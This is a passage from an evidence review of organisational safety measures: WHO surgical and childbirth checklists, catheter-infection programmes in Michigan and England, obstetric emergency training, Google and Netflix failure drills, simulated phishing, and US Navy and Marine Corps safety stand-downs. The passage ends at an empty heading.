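Haynes and colleagues tried the checklist in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and Ifakara, in Tanzania. They recorded results for 3,733 patients, introduced the checklist over a week to a month, and then recorded results for another 3,955. Deaths in hospital within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent. The share of patients with any major complication, including death, fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent.

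The hospitals changed several things at once. Before each hospital introduced the checklist, the researchers told it where its care was falling short. None of the eight had previously held standard team briefings. Three also had to change where staff gave antibiotics, because patients who received them on the ward often had to wait too long for surgery.

The researchers also tracked six safety steps, such as counting sponges and giving antibiotics on time. Staff did all six for 34 per cent of patients before the checklist and 57 per cent afterwards. At one of the poorer hospitals, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30 to 96 per cent and wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent, as one would expect if the list prompted staff to give a treatment that works. But complications also fell, from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent, at a hospital in a rich country where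 staff did all six steps for 94 per cent of patients both before and after the checklist. The new briefings may have helped there, but the researchers could not measure how well teams carried them out. The fall may also have had a cause unrelated to the checklist.

People often work more carefully when they think someone is watching, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Complications fell whether or not a data collector was in the operating room, but this does not rule the effect out, because teams without an observer also knew about the study.

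Britain's National Health Service began a national programme within weeks of publication, and the WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year. *Surgical checklists*, a paper on the human factors, called the evaluations "overwhelmingly positive" but noted problems with how hospitals used the list.

A much larger test came from Ontario, Canada, which from July 2010 required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared about 109,000 operations at 101 hospitals before each adopted a checklist with about 106,000 afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, deaths within 30 days or during the hospital stay went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent (odds ratio 0.91, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.80 to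 1.03). Complications went from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent (odds ratio 0.97, interval 0.90 to 1.03).

Neither change was statistically significant. The interval for deaths is consistent with a worthwhile reduction of up to about 20 per cent. The interval for complications makes a fall of much more than 10 per cent unlikely, whereas Haynes and colleagues had reported a fall of 36 per cent. The Ontario researchers took complications from administrative records, which can miss complications but are unlikely to be wrong about deaths.

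In a reply published by Longwoods, several leaders of the Canadian checklist effort disputed the study's methods and feared that it would do patients a disservice.

### A stepped-wedge trial in Norway

The eight-hospital and Ontario studies were both before-and-after comparisons, so neither could separate the effect of the checklist from other changes over the same period. A stepped-wedge trial is one way to do this. Units adopt a measure one after another, in random order, until all have it, and researchers record results in every unit throughout. They can then compare each unit's results before and after it adopts the measure, and also compare them with results from units still waiting at the time. If complications fall because of a new drug, they should also fall in the waiting units, and the analysis can allow for it.

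In its simplest form, the statistical model is

log-odds of a complication = unit effect + period effect + θ × (1 if the unit has the checklist, 0 if not).

The unit effect accounts for heart surgery being riskier than hip surgery, the period effect accounts for changes that affect all units, and θ is the effect of the checklist. If all units adopt the checklist on the same day, analysts cannot separate θ from the period effect.

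Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, used this design in two Norwegian hospitals. Their units were five surgical specialties. After three months without the list, one specialty adopted it every three to four weeks, in an order that the researchers drew by lot:

| Specialty | Baseline | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
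|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthopaedic | No list | List | List | List | List | List |
| Cardiothoracic | No list | No list | List | List | List | List |
| Neurosurgery | No list | No list | No list | List | List | List |
| General | No list | No list | No list | No list | List | List |
| Urologic | No list | No list | No list | No list | No list | List |

The design suits organisations that can train only one department at a time. It also avoids asking a surgical team to use the checklist for one patient but not for the next.

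Complications fell from 19.9 per cent of operations without the checklist to 11.5 per cent of those where staff completed all three parts. After adjusting for specialty, date, the patient's health and other factors, the odds of a complication were 1.95 times as high without the checklist (95 per cent confidence interval 1.59 to 2.40). With the checklist, patients went home 0.8 days sooner on average. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance.

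Orthopaedics adopted the checklist first and so used it longest. Orthopaedic operations made up a third of those done without the checklist but 55 per cent of those done after its introduction, and orthopaedic patients have far fewer complications than heart patients. The unadjusted fall therefore exaggerates the benefit. The adjusted estimate allows for specialty, but there were only five units, so an unrelated change in one could still affect the result by more than the confidence interval suggests.

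Staff skipped part or all of the checklist in 820 of the 3,083 operations after its introduction, and the adjusted estimate leaves these out. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a systematic review of 25 studies, criticised this exclusion because nobody had recorded why staff skipped the checklist. With those operations included, the complication rate was 12.4 per cent, still much lower than the 19.9 per cent before the checklist. The implied rate in the 820 operations alone is about 15 per cent, so complications were less common after the checklist's introduction even where staff did not complete it. Partial use may have helped, but the change in the mix of operations probably explains some of the difference.

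The review also describes a trial in an Indian hospital that randomised 700 individual patients. Deaths, bleeding and wound complications fell with the checklist, but the total complication rate did not change. The treating teams knew which patients were in which group, and may have carried habits from the checklist over to patients assigned to go without it.

### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

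The best-known success for a medical checklist came from intensive care. Doctors there often put a central venous catheter, a tube for giving drugs and fluids, into a large vein near the heart, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes a programme in 103 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan. The programme promoted five practices: washing hands, covering the patient and staff with full sterile barriers, cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoiding the groin where possible, and removing catheters that patients no longer needed.

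The checklist of these practices was one part of a much larger programme. Each unit chose a doctor and a nurse to lead the work, and kept the necessary supplies on one cart. Except in an emergency, staff stopped any colleague who was not following the practices, much as any sailor on a carrier's deck could suspend flying. The units regularly received their infection figures and also ran a wider programme to improve their safety culture. The researchers wrote to hospital chief executives asking them to stock chlorhexidine. When the project began, 19 per cent of the hospitals included it in their catheter kits. Six weeks after the letter, 64 per cent had it on the carts.

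Researchers measure these infections per 1,000 catheter-days, where a catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day. The mean rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months and stayed there, but a unit can record zero in a quarter without having eliminated infections. A typical unit had about 500 catheter-days in a quarter, so at a rate of 1.4 it would average 0.7 infections per quarter and record none in about half of all quarters (e^−0.7 is about 0.5).

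The study had no comparison group. The researchers could not randomise the units because all of them wanted to take part and choose their own starting date. Of the 103 units, 48 supplied no figures from before the programme, but the fall was at least as large in the 53 that reported continuously from the start.

England then tried to repeat the result. Its programme, Matching Michigan, ran from 2009 to 2011 in more than 200 intensive care units, which joined in four groups at different times. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, report that the adult units finished with 1.48 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, almost exactly the Michigan rate. But infections were falling just as fast in units that had not yet joined. The first group started at 3.7, and each later group started at about the rate the previous group had reached with the programme. Infections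 that patients caught outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, also fell just as quickly.

The programme would have looked like a success if all the English units had started together. The staggered start was not random, so the study was not a true stepped-wedge trial, but it still revealed the trend. The evaluation, *‘Matching Michigan’*, concluded that the fall in infections was probably part of a wider improvement in infection control. The government had been pressing hospitals to reduce infections since the mid-2000s, and much the same catheter practices had been official policy since 2007. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, a later surveillance study, points out that the units also differed in how they detected and reported infections.

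Later evidence for the Michigan programme is stronger than the evidence from its English copy. Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which other hospitals using the programme improved faster than the background trend.

### The BetterBirth trial

The WHO also has a 28-item checklist for childbirth. Birth attendants use it on admission, before the mother starts pushing or has a caesarean, soon after the birth, and before discharge. *Outcomes of a Coaching-Based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist Program in India* (Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues, 2017) reports the BetterBirth trial, which tested the checklist in the state of Uttar Pradesh. The researchers matched 120 health facilities in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to receive the checklist and eight months of coaching. The trial covered more than 300,000 women and newborns.

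After two months, observers found that coached staff did 73 per cent of the recommended steps, compared with 42 per cent in the other facilities. At twelve months, four months after the coaching ended, the figures were 62 and 44 per cent. But this did not make mothers or babies measurably safer. The main outcome was a stillbirth, the death of the mother or baby, or a serious complication for the mother within seven days. It occurred in 15.1 per cent of cases with the programme and 15.3 per cent without it (relative risk 0.99, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.83 to 1.18).

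BetterBirth separately measured whether staff did the safety steps (a process measure) and how much harm occurred (an outcome measure). Judged by the process measure alone, the programme would have looked like a clear success.

Kaplan (2026), in *The WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist*, pooled data from India, Indonesia and Pakistan. Use of the checklist was associated with a rise of 24 percentage points in recommended practices. Mortality did not differ in the full sample of more than 160,000 mother-newborn pairs, but there were 9.76 fewer stillbirths per 1,000 births where observers saw staff using the list. The checklist may prevent stillbirths when staff use it, with the effect diluted in the full sample by the many births where they ignored it. But staff may also have taken more care because somebody was watching, or used the list more often when a birth was going well.

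### Why the results differ

Before-and-after studies without a comparison group probably overstate what checklists achieve. Haynes and colleagues argued that a background trend could hardly produce such a large change in less than a year, but infections in English intensive care fell by about 60 per cent in two years for reasons largely unrelated to the programme. Selective publication may add to the overstatement. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting the list and three had significantly more. If just those six had published their results, readers would have seen only the improvements.

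Differences in study design cannot explain all of the disagreement. The Ontario study was also a before-and-after comparison, and a trend towards safer surgery would have made the checklist look better than it was. The Norwegian trial found a large reduction in harm and BetterBirth found none, although both used random assignment.

Another possibility is that staff in Ontario ticked the boxes without having the conversations. Hospitals there reported using the list in at least 98 per cent of operations after June 2010. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reported that the patient safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted these figures in an editorial accompanying the study. The province had not required formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or took another special measure. English intensive care had a similar problem. Dixon-Woods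 and colleagues visited 17 units in the programme and found only eight where staff understood that they should use the checklist while inserting the catheter. Only two did so consistently. Others treated it as a form to complete afterwards, when it could no longer prevent a mistake.

Ticking boxes is a plausible explanation, but the figures that seem to support it best are hard to interpret. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff completed the whole checklist in only 39 per cent of operations. Compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death were 77 per cent lower when staff completed it and 57 per cent higher when they did not use it at all. Not using a checklist would not itself raise the odds above their earlier level, so staff must have skipped it more often in the most dangerous cases. A patient who collapses during surgery may also never reach the sign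 out, which leaves the checklist incomplete. Any comparison between completed and incomplete checklists has this weakness, including the one in Norway.

Low baseline risk may also have mattered, since safe hospitals have less harm to prevent. Ontario's death rate before the checklist was less than half that of the eight hospitals, partly because about 60 per cent of its patients went home the same day. If low risk had hidden the checklist's benefit, the benefit should have been clearer among sicker patients. Deaths after emergency operations fell from 4.51 to 4.12 per cent. This relative fall of about 9 per cent was similar to that in the whole sample, and neither was statistically significant. Low baseline risk is a better explanation for the results on catheter infections in England, where almost two-thirds of units had no infections in a given month, but it cannot explain the BetterBirth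 results, because harm was common there.

A shortage of skills or equipment more likely explains the Indian result. A checklist can remind a birth attendant to measure blood pressure, but if the reading reveals a dangerous condition, the woman needs drugs and perhaps a surgeon. PHCPI's *India*, a profile of the country's primary care, suggests that staff need enough basic training before they adopt such tools, and that conditions outside the clinic also affect survival. Poor adherence may also have contributed, since even the coached staff were omitting more than a third of the steps by the end. In Michigan, by contrast, the organisers asked hospitals to stock the antiseptic, and most soon had it on their carts. The eight surgical hospitals already had antibiotics and pulse oximeters, so the checklist only had to make staff use them more reliably.

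### The list and the culture around it

Two of the Michigan programme's leaders, Christine Goeschel and Peter Pronovost, thought the checklist was getting too much of the credit. In *Reality Check for Checklists*, a 2009 comment in *The Lancet*, they and the sociologists Charles Bosk and Mary Dixon-Woods argued that a list cannot by itself solve a social problem. For example, a nurse may see from the list that a doctor has skipped a step but not dare to say so.

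Dixon-Woods, Bosk and others later proposed a fuller explanation for Michigan's success. According to a summary by Dixon-Woods and colleagues, units wanted to match their peers, and regular meetings and calls drew them into a close network. Staff came to see infections as a problem they could solve together. Several measures built their commitment, and infection figures made poor results hard to ignore. The organisers mostly relied on persuasion but occasionally threatened sanctions.

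The English programme copied most of the practical measures but little of this social activity. Units met at two training events and hardly at all after that, and many staff saw the programme as another government order. In one unit, someone crossed out "Matching Michigan" on a file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan". The programme changed little in 11 of the 17 units. Five used it to strengthen work already under way, and one changed completely.

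One unit discovered that its infection rate was far higher than the staff believed. A consultant, the most senior grade of hospital doctor, then had senior nurses watch each catheter insertion and interrupt when they saw a mistake, even when a consultant was doing the insertion. Elsewhere, a junior doctor described inserting catheters with only gloves for protection because the consultant in charge did it that way. Both accounts suggest that a checklist's effect depends heavily on whether junior staff can enforce it. Ontario's results also fit this view. According to Urbach and colleagues, the other studies with effects as large as the eight-hospital study's had added extensive team training or used a much longer set of checklists that ran from before surgery to discharge.

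The social explanation also has difficulties. English units reduced their infections without the network thought to have been so important in Michigan. Dixon-Woods and colleagues concluded that consistent use of good catheter practices probably mattered most, and that units could achieve this in different ways. In Norway, complications fell, although a parallel study found no improvement in operating-room safety culture. However, staff there said they could handle complex situations better, and the researchers noticed teams introducing themselves and holding briefings. These habits may change before a questionnaire can detect a difference in culture.

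Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues (2019), in *Causal analysis of World Health Organizationʼs surgical safety checklist implementation quality*, defended the checklist with further data from one of the Norwegian hospitals. When staff completed all three parts, the share of patients given antibiotics before the first cut rose from 54.5 to 63.1 per cent, and the use of warming blankets rose from 35.3 to 42.4 per cent. Surgical infections fell from 7.4 to 3.6 per cent. The researchers concluded that a well-implemented checklist improves care, which then reduces complications.

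The changes in care look too small to explain such a large fall in infections. About nine more patients in every hundred received antibiotics on time, which could halve the infection rate only if those nine would otherwise have had about half of all infections. The checklist may also have helped in other ways, such as by improving communication, or the operations with a completed list may have been less risky to begin with.

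To settle the dispute, researchers would need to give some units the checklist alone and others the checklist with training, coaching and regular feedback. Pronovost and colleagues did not evaluate the parts of their programme separately, and BetterBirth tested the list and the coaching together.

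## Emergency drills in hospitals and technology companies

A midwife can work for months without seeing a baby's shoulders get stuck during birth, and a software engineer may never see an entire data centre fail. Drills give people practice in such events and can expose faults that nobody would notice in ordinary work, such as a locked equipment cupboard, an out-of-date telephone number or two managers who each expect the other to take charge. Emergency controls also need testing because they can fail when needed, as an automatic stop did at OpenAI in 2026. Organisers can also time the response and compare it with the time a real emergency would allow.

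Drills differ in how realistic they are. In a discussion exercise, often called a tabletop exercise, people talk through what they would do. This takes few resources and can reveal that nobody knows who has the authority to shut something down. But somebody can say "I would call the on-call engineer" without finding out whether the engineer would answer. In a simulation, people carry out the response on a stand-in, such as a mannequin or a copy of a computer system. In a live test, they disable part of a working system and see whether the equipment and staff cope. Live tests are the most realistic, but they can cause the kind of failure they are meant to prevent.

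Hospitals rely on simulations, sometimes on the real ward with the real equipment, because they cannot stop a patient's heart for practice. Software companies can more easily test live systems, because they can usually switch a disabled server back on.

### Maternity training in Bristol

In shoulder dystocia, a baby's head is born but a shoulder catches behind the mother's pelvic bone. Staff have only a few minutes to free the baby before lack of oxygen does serious damage. Pulling too hard can injure the brachial plexus, the nerves that control the arm. In the late 1990s shoulder dystocia occurred in about 2 per cent of births at Southmead Hospital in Bristol.

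Southmead began training its maternity staff for emergencies in 2000, with a course now known as PROMPT (Practical Obstetric Multi-Professional Training). Midwives, obstetricians and anaesthetists practise together where they work. According to *Prevention of brachial plexus injury* (Crofts, Lenguerrand and colleagues, 2016), the course lasted one day and included 30 minutes of practice on shoulder dystocia.

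In 2006 Tim Draycott and colleagues reported on more than 19,000 births before and after obstetric emergency training began. They used the Apgar score, a 0-to-10 rating of a newborn's colour, heart rate, reflexes, muscle tone and breathing. According to Collins (2021), in *Understanding the Implementation of Obstetric Emergency Training*, the rate of babies scoring 6 or less five minutes after birth fell from 86.6 to 44.6 per 10,000. The rate of brain injuries from lack of oxygen fell from 27.3 to 13.6, but these were rare, with 23 cases before the training and 15 afterwards.

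A second study, *Improving neonatal outcome through practical shoulder dystocia training* (Draycott, Crofts and colleagues, 2008), covered only shoulder dystocia. It reviewed the notes of births from 1996 to 1999 and from 2001 to 2004. The share of affected babies who were injured fell from 9.3 per cent (about 30 of 324) to 2.3 per cent (6 of 262). Contemporary Pediatrics' *Shoulder Dystocia Training Improves Neonatal Outcomes* noted that one of the researchers was a consultant to the company that made the training mannequin.

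The improvement lasted. Between 2009 and 2012, eight babies had a brachial plexus injury after 562 cases of shoulder dystocia, and none of the injuries was permanent. Staff were recording shoulder dystocia more often by then, in 3.3 per cent of births, so the later figures may include milder cases. More frequent recording can't explain the first fall in injuries, because the recorded rate was about 2 per cent both before and just after the training began.

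These were before-and-after studies at one hospital, so they share the weakness of the early checklist studies. But a general trend towards safer births is not an obvious explanation. Collins describes a large teaching hospital in Oxford where brachial plexus injuries increased over 15 years, even though staff more often used the standard first manoeuvre for freeing the baby's shoulders.

Other measurements suggest how the training might have worked. *Practical obstetric multi-professional training (PROMPT)* (Papageorgiou, Brodowski and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the course, reports that 43 per cent of trainees could deliver the baby in a simulated shoulder dystocia before training and 83 per cent could afterwards. The time from diagnosis to delivery also fell from 25 to 14 minutes in real cases of cord prolapse, in which the umbilical cord slips out ahead of the baby and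 may lose its blood flow.

### The THISTLE trial in Scotland

The THISTLE trial tested whether PROMPT would work across a whole health service. It had a stepped-wedge design, in which 12 maternity units were to adopt the course in random order (Lenguerrand, Winter and colleagues, 2020, *Effect of hands-on interprofessional simulation training for local emergencies in Scotland*). Four trainers from each unit attended a two-day programme, according to the trial's public registration (ISRCTN, *Trial of Hands-on Interprofessional Simulation Training for Local Emergencies*). They were then supposed to teach everyone else in their unit.

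The trial covered 87,204 births between 2014 and 2016. The proportion of babies with low Apgar scores rose from 1.32 per cent before the training to 1.59 per cent afterwards. The researchers then adjusted for the trend over time. When they classified births by each unit's scheduled start date, the odds of a low score were 21 per cent lower with the training (odds ratio 0.79, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.63 to 1.01). But some units started early, others started late and two never ran the course. When the researchers used the actual start dates, they found no improvement (odds ratio 1.01, interval 0.84 to 1.22).

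The first estimate is consistent with a worthwhile benefit. But because it uses the planned dates, it counts some births as taking place after training when the staff had not yet taken the course, which usually makes an effective measure look weaker than it is. If the training worked, using the actual dates should have strengthened the result, but the effect disappeared. The second estimate is not decisive either, because the actual dates did not follow the random order, and units that started early may differ from those that delayed. Units that had been using the course for longer did no better. Lenguerrand and colleagues concluded that PROMPT, as the Scottish units ran it, had no effect on low Apgar scores.

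### Why Scotland did not match Bristol

The Scottish units often ran a different course. According to Papageorgiou and colleagues, some left out the session on monitoring the baby's heartbeat, and several also left out shoulder dystocia. Some units ran courses more often than others. Shoulder dystocia training was compulsory in Bristol. The Scottish researchers could not find out what share of staff had attended, but they thought it unlikely that units had trained 90 to 95 per cent within a year, the coverage associated with good results elsewhere.

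Much of the problem was getting staff to the course. According to an interview published by the Health Foundation, a British charity, English maternity units got an insurance discount for training staff. Scottish units had no discount and found it hard to release people from the wards. Collins studied four of the Scottish units through interviews, focus groups and observation. Staff shortages kept people away, and the courses relied too heavily on goodwill. Some staff disliked role-playing or were afraid of failing in front of colleagues. Training went better where managers supported it and a few enthusiasts kept it going, and smaller units started sooner.

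Before the training, 1.32 per cent of babies in the Scottish units had low Apgar scores, compared with 0.87 per cent in Bristol. The two studies selected births slightly differently, but Scotland seems to have had at least as much harm to prevent, so low risk does not explain the difference.

The course may not have been the main reason for Bristol's success. A hospital that invents its own emergency training probably has unusually committed staff, who may have been improving care in other ways. The Health Foundation later funded research into Southmead because some units that adopted PROMPT had improved substantially while others had made limited progress. The foundation suggested that the training alone might not fully explain the hospital's results.

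Wales tried to avoid Scotland's problems by giving its units continuing help. *PROMPT Wales project* (Renwick, Hookes and colleagues, 2021) describes a national team of midwives, obstetricians and an anaesthetist who visited units, helped to plan the courses and coached the local trainers. The team attended 100 of the 107 courses held in 2019. All 12 Welsh units ran PROMPT, and between 82.5 and 100 per cent of their maternity staff attended within 15 months. This shows that a health service can spread the course without losing most of its content. The paper does not report whether births became safer, and in the BetterBirth trial in India, better practice did not reduce harm.

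### Crisis checklists in simulated operations

Researchers can seldom randomly assign surgical teams to different ways of handling real emergencies, because these are rare and urgent. In a simulator, they can give several teams the same emergency and see which method works best. Arriaga and colleagues did this in 2013 with crisis checklists for surgery.

Seventeen operating-theatre teams from three Boston-area hospitals took part in 106 simulated crises. These included severe allergic reactions, air bubbles in the bloodstream, and heavy bleeding followed by a dangerous heart rhythm, according to NEJM Clinician. Each team had checklists for half its scenarios and worked from memory for the rest, Becker's ASC reported. This let the researchers compare each team with itself, so differences in skill between teams could not explain the result.

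American Medical News' *Checklists help improve handling of surgical crises* (2013) reported that, in a randomised trial of simulated crises, teams missed 6 per cent of the life-saving steps with checklists and 23 per cent without them. The effect was large, but the trial measured what teams did for a simulated patient, so it cannot show how many real patients would survive. Everyone also knew that a crisis was coming and had the right checklist available. In a real operation, somebody has to recognise the crisis, remember that a checklist exists and find it. Hospitals could test those steps with unannounced drills.

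### Breaking live systems at Google and Netflix

Google has run its Disaster Recovery Testing programme, or DiRT, since 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected*, an account from inside the company published in Communications of the ACM, describes an annual event that lasts several days and involves hundreds of staff. The organisers break live systems on purpose. They also keep certain managers and experts out of the exercise to see whether the others can manage without them.

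In the first major outage they tested, the organisers shut down the main servers that held Google's source code. They found that several critical functions depended on those servers and had no copy elsewhere. After fixing these faults, they simulated an earthquake near the company's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and took down a real data centre.

Some teams responded by moving their services from the data centre to their own desktop computers. The organisers then disconnected the Mountain View campus, since an earthquake would probably have hit it too, and those services failed. The outage also disrupted the systems that check passwords, which locked most teams out of their computers. The engineers could not work, so they all went to dinner at once and overwhelmed the cafeterias.

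The earthquake exposed confusion about authority as well as technical faults. Offices elsewhere in the world were supposed to take over emergency calls, but redirecting the calls required a system that the outage had disabled. A system for approving business decisions switched over to another site, but the only people who could give the approvals or appoint someone else to do so were all in Mountain View.

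In another test, a data centre had to run on backup generators for a long time and needed a large amount of diesel. Google had a written procedure for emergency spending, but the staff on site did not know where to find it. One employee offered to put the six-figure cost on a personal credit card.

DiRT's live tests have caused accidental outages and lost revenue, so Google has experts from several departments review each test beforehand and requires a plan for undoing it. A command centre monitors all the tests and can reverse them. Engineers can exempt a service they already know would fail and record it as a failure, but no service can pass without taking the test. They may try a new test in a sandbox first, although the sandbox sometimes differs enough from the live system to make the result less realistic.

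Netflix made deliberately breaking live systems part of ordinary work. Around 2010 its engineers wrote Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours, when people are available to respond. Because any server might shut down, engineers have a strong reason to build services that can survive without it. This approach became known as chaos engineering. Google's account similarly recommends that teams test common failures continuously and keep the big annual event for complicated ones.

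Neither company ran a controlled trial, so the number of outages the tests prevented is unknown. But no control group is needed to establish that a backup system failed or that nobody could find a procedure. There is therefore stronger evidence that drills find faults than that they improve people's skills.

### Simulated phishing at a health system

Phishing emails are meant to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many organisations send their staff harmless imitations and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this method among 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California. The trial ran for eight monthly rounds in 2023.

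The health system divided its staff into five groups. Those in the control group who clicked a link saw only an ordinary error page. The other groups each got one of four lessons, either a page to read or a set of questions to answer, with either general advice or advice about the email they had just received. Employees received the emails in different orders, so that an easy email in one month would not look like an effect of training.

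On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The odds of clicking were 9.5 per cent lower with training (95 per cent confidence interval 5.0 to 13.7 per cent), so the effect was probably real, but it was small compared with the differences between emails. Fewer than 2 per cent of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 31 per cent clicked on one about a change in holiday policy. Training made almost no difference to clicks on the holiday message. Without a control group, an organisation could easily mistake the effect of less convincing emails for an improvement in its staff.

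Employees had also taken a compulsory annual computer security course, at different times of the year. Those who had taken it recently were about as likely to click as those who had taken it many months before.

Inattention probably explains much of this. Over half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24 per cent of them. Employees who did not click received no lesson that month, although many of them clicked on a later email. By the end, 56 per cent of all staff had clicked at least once.

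Among employees in the interactive groups, those who completed a lesson later had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking than those who had not. Ho and colleagues thought this might be a real benefit, because people who completed the reading-only lessons did not improve. But an interactive lesson takes more effort to finish, so the people who finished one may have been more careful to begin with.

A larger effect might require more than a few seconds of practice. The exercise still worked well as a measurement. A health system that knows more than half its staff will click on a fake email within eight months has good reason to protect its computers in ways that do not depend on everyone spotting such emails.

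### When drills help

Papageorgiou and colleagues report that PROMPT was followed by some improvement in 37 of 42 studies. The count gives equal weight to small before-and-after studies and national trials, and it includes studies that measured only knowledge or performance in simulations. They also summarise a 2019 Cochrane review of 11 randomised trials of interactive emergency training, covering more than 300,000 patients. That review concluded, with low certainty, that the training may make little or no difference to survival. It also found no consistent advantage in training people at their own workplace, mixing professions or reaching a larger share of staff. Advice about how to run a drill therefore depends mostly on smaller studies and practical experience.

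Realism seems to help when it concerns the task itself. Siassakos, Crofts and colleagues report in *The active components of effective training in obstetric emergencies* that general teamwork courses borrowed from aviation had not improved births, but courses combining teamwork with obstetric emergencies had. Expensive equipment is less clearly worthwhile. In one trial, 94 per cent of staff who trained on a realistic mannequin could deliver the simulated baby afterwards, compared with 72 per cent of those who used a simple one, but the simple-mannequin group called for a paediatrician more often. Realism is not enough by itself, since people learned little from the phishing emails even though they arrived in their real inboxes.

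Papageorgiou and colleagues describe a study in which 19 teams treated a simulated patient with eclampsia, a dangerous form of seizure in pregnancy. Teams whose members knew more or had better manual skills were no faster at giving the right drug. The faster teams announced the emergency earlier, and their members more often confirmed instructions aloud. This is a good reason to train whole teams, because people can't practise either habit properly on their own.

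PROMPT's designers also wanted teams to train in their own maternity units, according to the King's Fund, a health charity. A randomised trial in eight English hospitals found that staff learned as much in their own hospitals as at a specialist simulation centre, and at lower cost. Training on site can also expose faults in a unit's equipment and procedures. But units can have too much control over the course. Scottish units had enough freedom to drop important parts of it, while Welsh units adapted it with help from people who knew which parts to keep.

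Skills fade, so one drill is unlikely to be enough. A Dutch trial of 24 maternity departments gave some of them a day of team training. The training did not reduce complications overall, but it halved the odds of injury to babies from shoulder dystocia (odds ratio 0.50, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.99). A later economic model based on the trial suggested that the benefits began to fade after about three months and that refresher sessions were worth their cost. Most of the cost is staff time. At Southmead, releasing staff from their normal duties accounted for 89 per cent of the programme's annual cost of about €149,000.

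According to Google's account, drills have almost no value unless somebody fixes the faults they reveal, and organisations should concentrate on fixing errors instead of reprimanding people or teams for them. The company's emergency communications plan told staff to join a conference call. In the first drill, only one person found the plan and joined the right call. In the next drill, more than 100 people found it, and the company learned that the line could hold only 40. During another call, someone put the line on hold and everybody else heard the hold music, so Google also needed a way to remove callers.

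## Safety stand-downs in the US Navy and at Los Alamos

A stand-down can interrupt work across a whole organisation, so it usually costs more than a drill and managers need a better reason to call one. In October 2020 and June 2022, the US Navy grounded most of its aviation units for a day after a run of crashes. In 2004, the director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which looks after nuclear weapons, stopped nearly all of the laboratory's work, and some activities did not return to normal for ten months.

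### Two one-day halts in naval aviation

On 20 October 2020 a Super Hornet fighter crashed near China Lake, California, and the pilot ejected safely. Three days later a training aircraft crashed in Foley, Alabama, killing the instructor and her student. On 26 October Vice Admiral Kenneth Whitesell, the commander of Naval Air Forces, ordered a stand-down in which all non-deployed aviation units stopped operations, according to USNI News' *air boss orders naval aviation safety stand down after two crashes* (2020). A U.S. Navy statement described the halt as a chance to improve how units managed and reduced risk.

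The 2022 halt followed three crashes in a week (The Washington Times, 2022). A Navy pilot died on 3 June when his Super Hornet crashed near Trona, California. On 8 June a Marine Corps Osprey aircraft crashed in the desert, killing all five people on board. A Navy helicopter crashed the next day, injuring one of its crew of four. The Navy held what it called a safety pause on 13 June. The U.S. Navy's *Navy aviation units hold safety pause* (2022) gives the agenda in a single sentence, which told units to review their risk-management practices and train in managing threats and errors.

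The Navy has no published threshold for calling a halt. A spokesman said it called one whenever there was "an unusual pattern" of incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Multiple Crashes in California, Navy Grounds Aircraft to ‘Reemphasize Safety’* (2022). The 2022 pause applied to all 171 of the Navy's aviation units, but deployed units could delay it until their operations allowed. The 2020 order covered only units that were not deployed.

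The exemption makes military sense, because a carrier protecting other ships can't stop flying. But the exemption can leave out some of the units most at risk. Steve Walsh (2026) reported in *Navy hits 10-year high for accidents on ships and in the air* that many of the Navy's worst incidents in 2026 involved ships deployed to conflicts.

The Marine Corps published a much fuller plan for its own aviation stand-down. Each unit had to stop for one day between 21 June and 1 July 2022. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Aviation Safety Stand Down* (2022), this window was meant to limit disruption to existing commitments. Under the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Aviation Safety Stand Down Guidance* (2022), everyone had to take part and nobody could do unrelated work. Leaders were to present a past mishap, pause several times to ask what people would do next, and then explain what had happened.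 Units also had to discuss at least three other topics. Headquarters' suggestions included checklist use, fatigue, morale and whether the unit had a "get it done" mentality.

Headquarters wanted junior Marines to speak up because investigations had often found that someone noticed a problem before a mishap, and that person was rarely the most senior one present. Carrier crews let any sailor suspend flying for much the same reason. After the stand-down, each unit had to send headquarters its five main concerns or recommendations, and headquarters planned to publish an analysis by the end of July.

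The Navy and the Marine Corps fixed the length of these halts but set no conditions for resuming operations. Marine units had to record that they had completed the training, but they could fly again without showing that they had corrected any problems. A one-day halt leaves time for a good discussion but not for finding out why several aircraft crashed. The Marine Corps had lost nine people in six serious mishaps in six months and acknowledged in its guidance that no common factor linked the mishaps, so the stand-down could not address a known cause.

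### Serious mishaps before and after the halts

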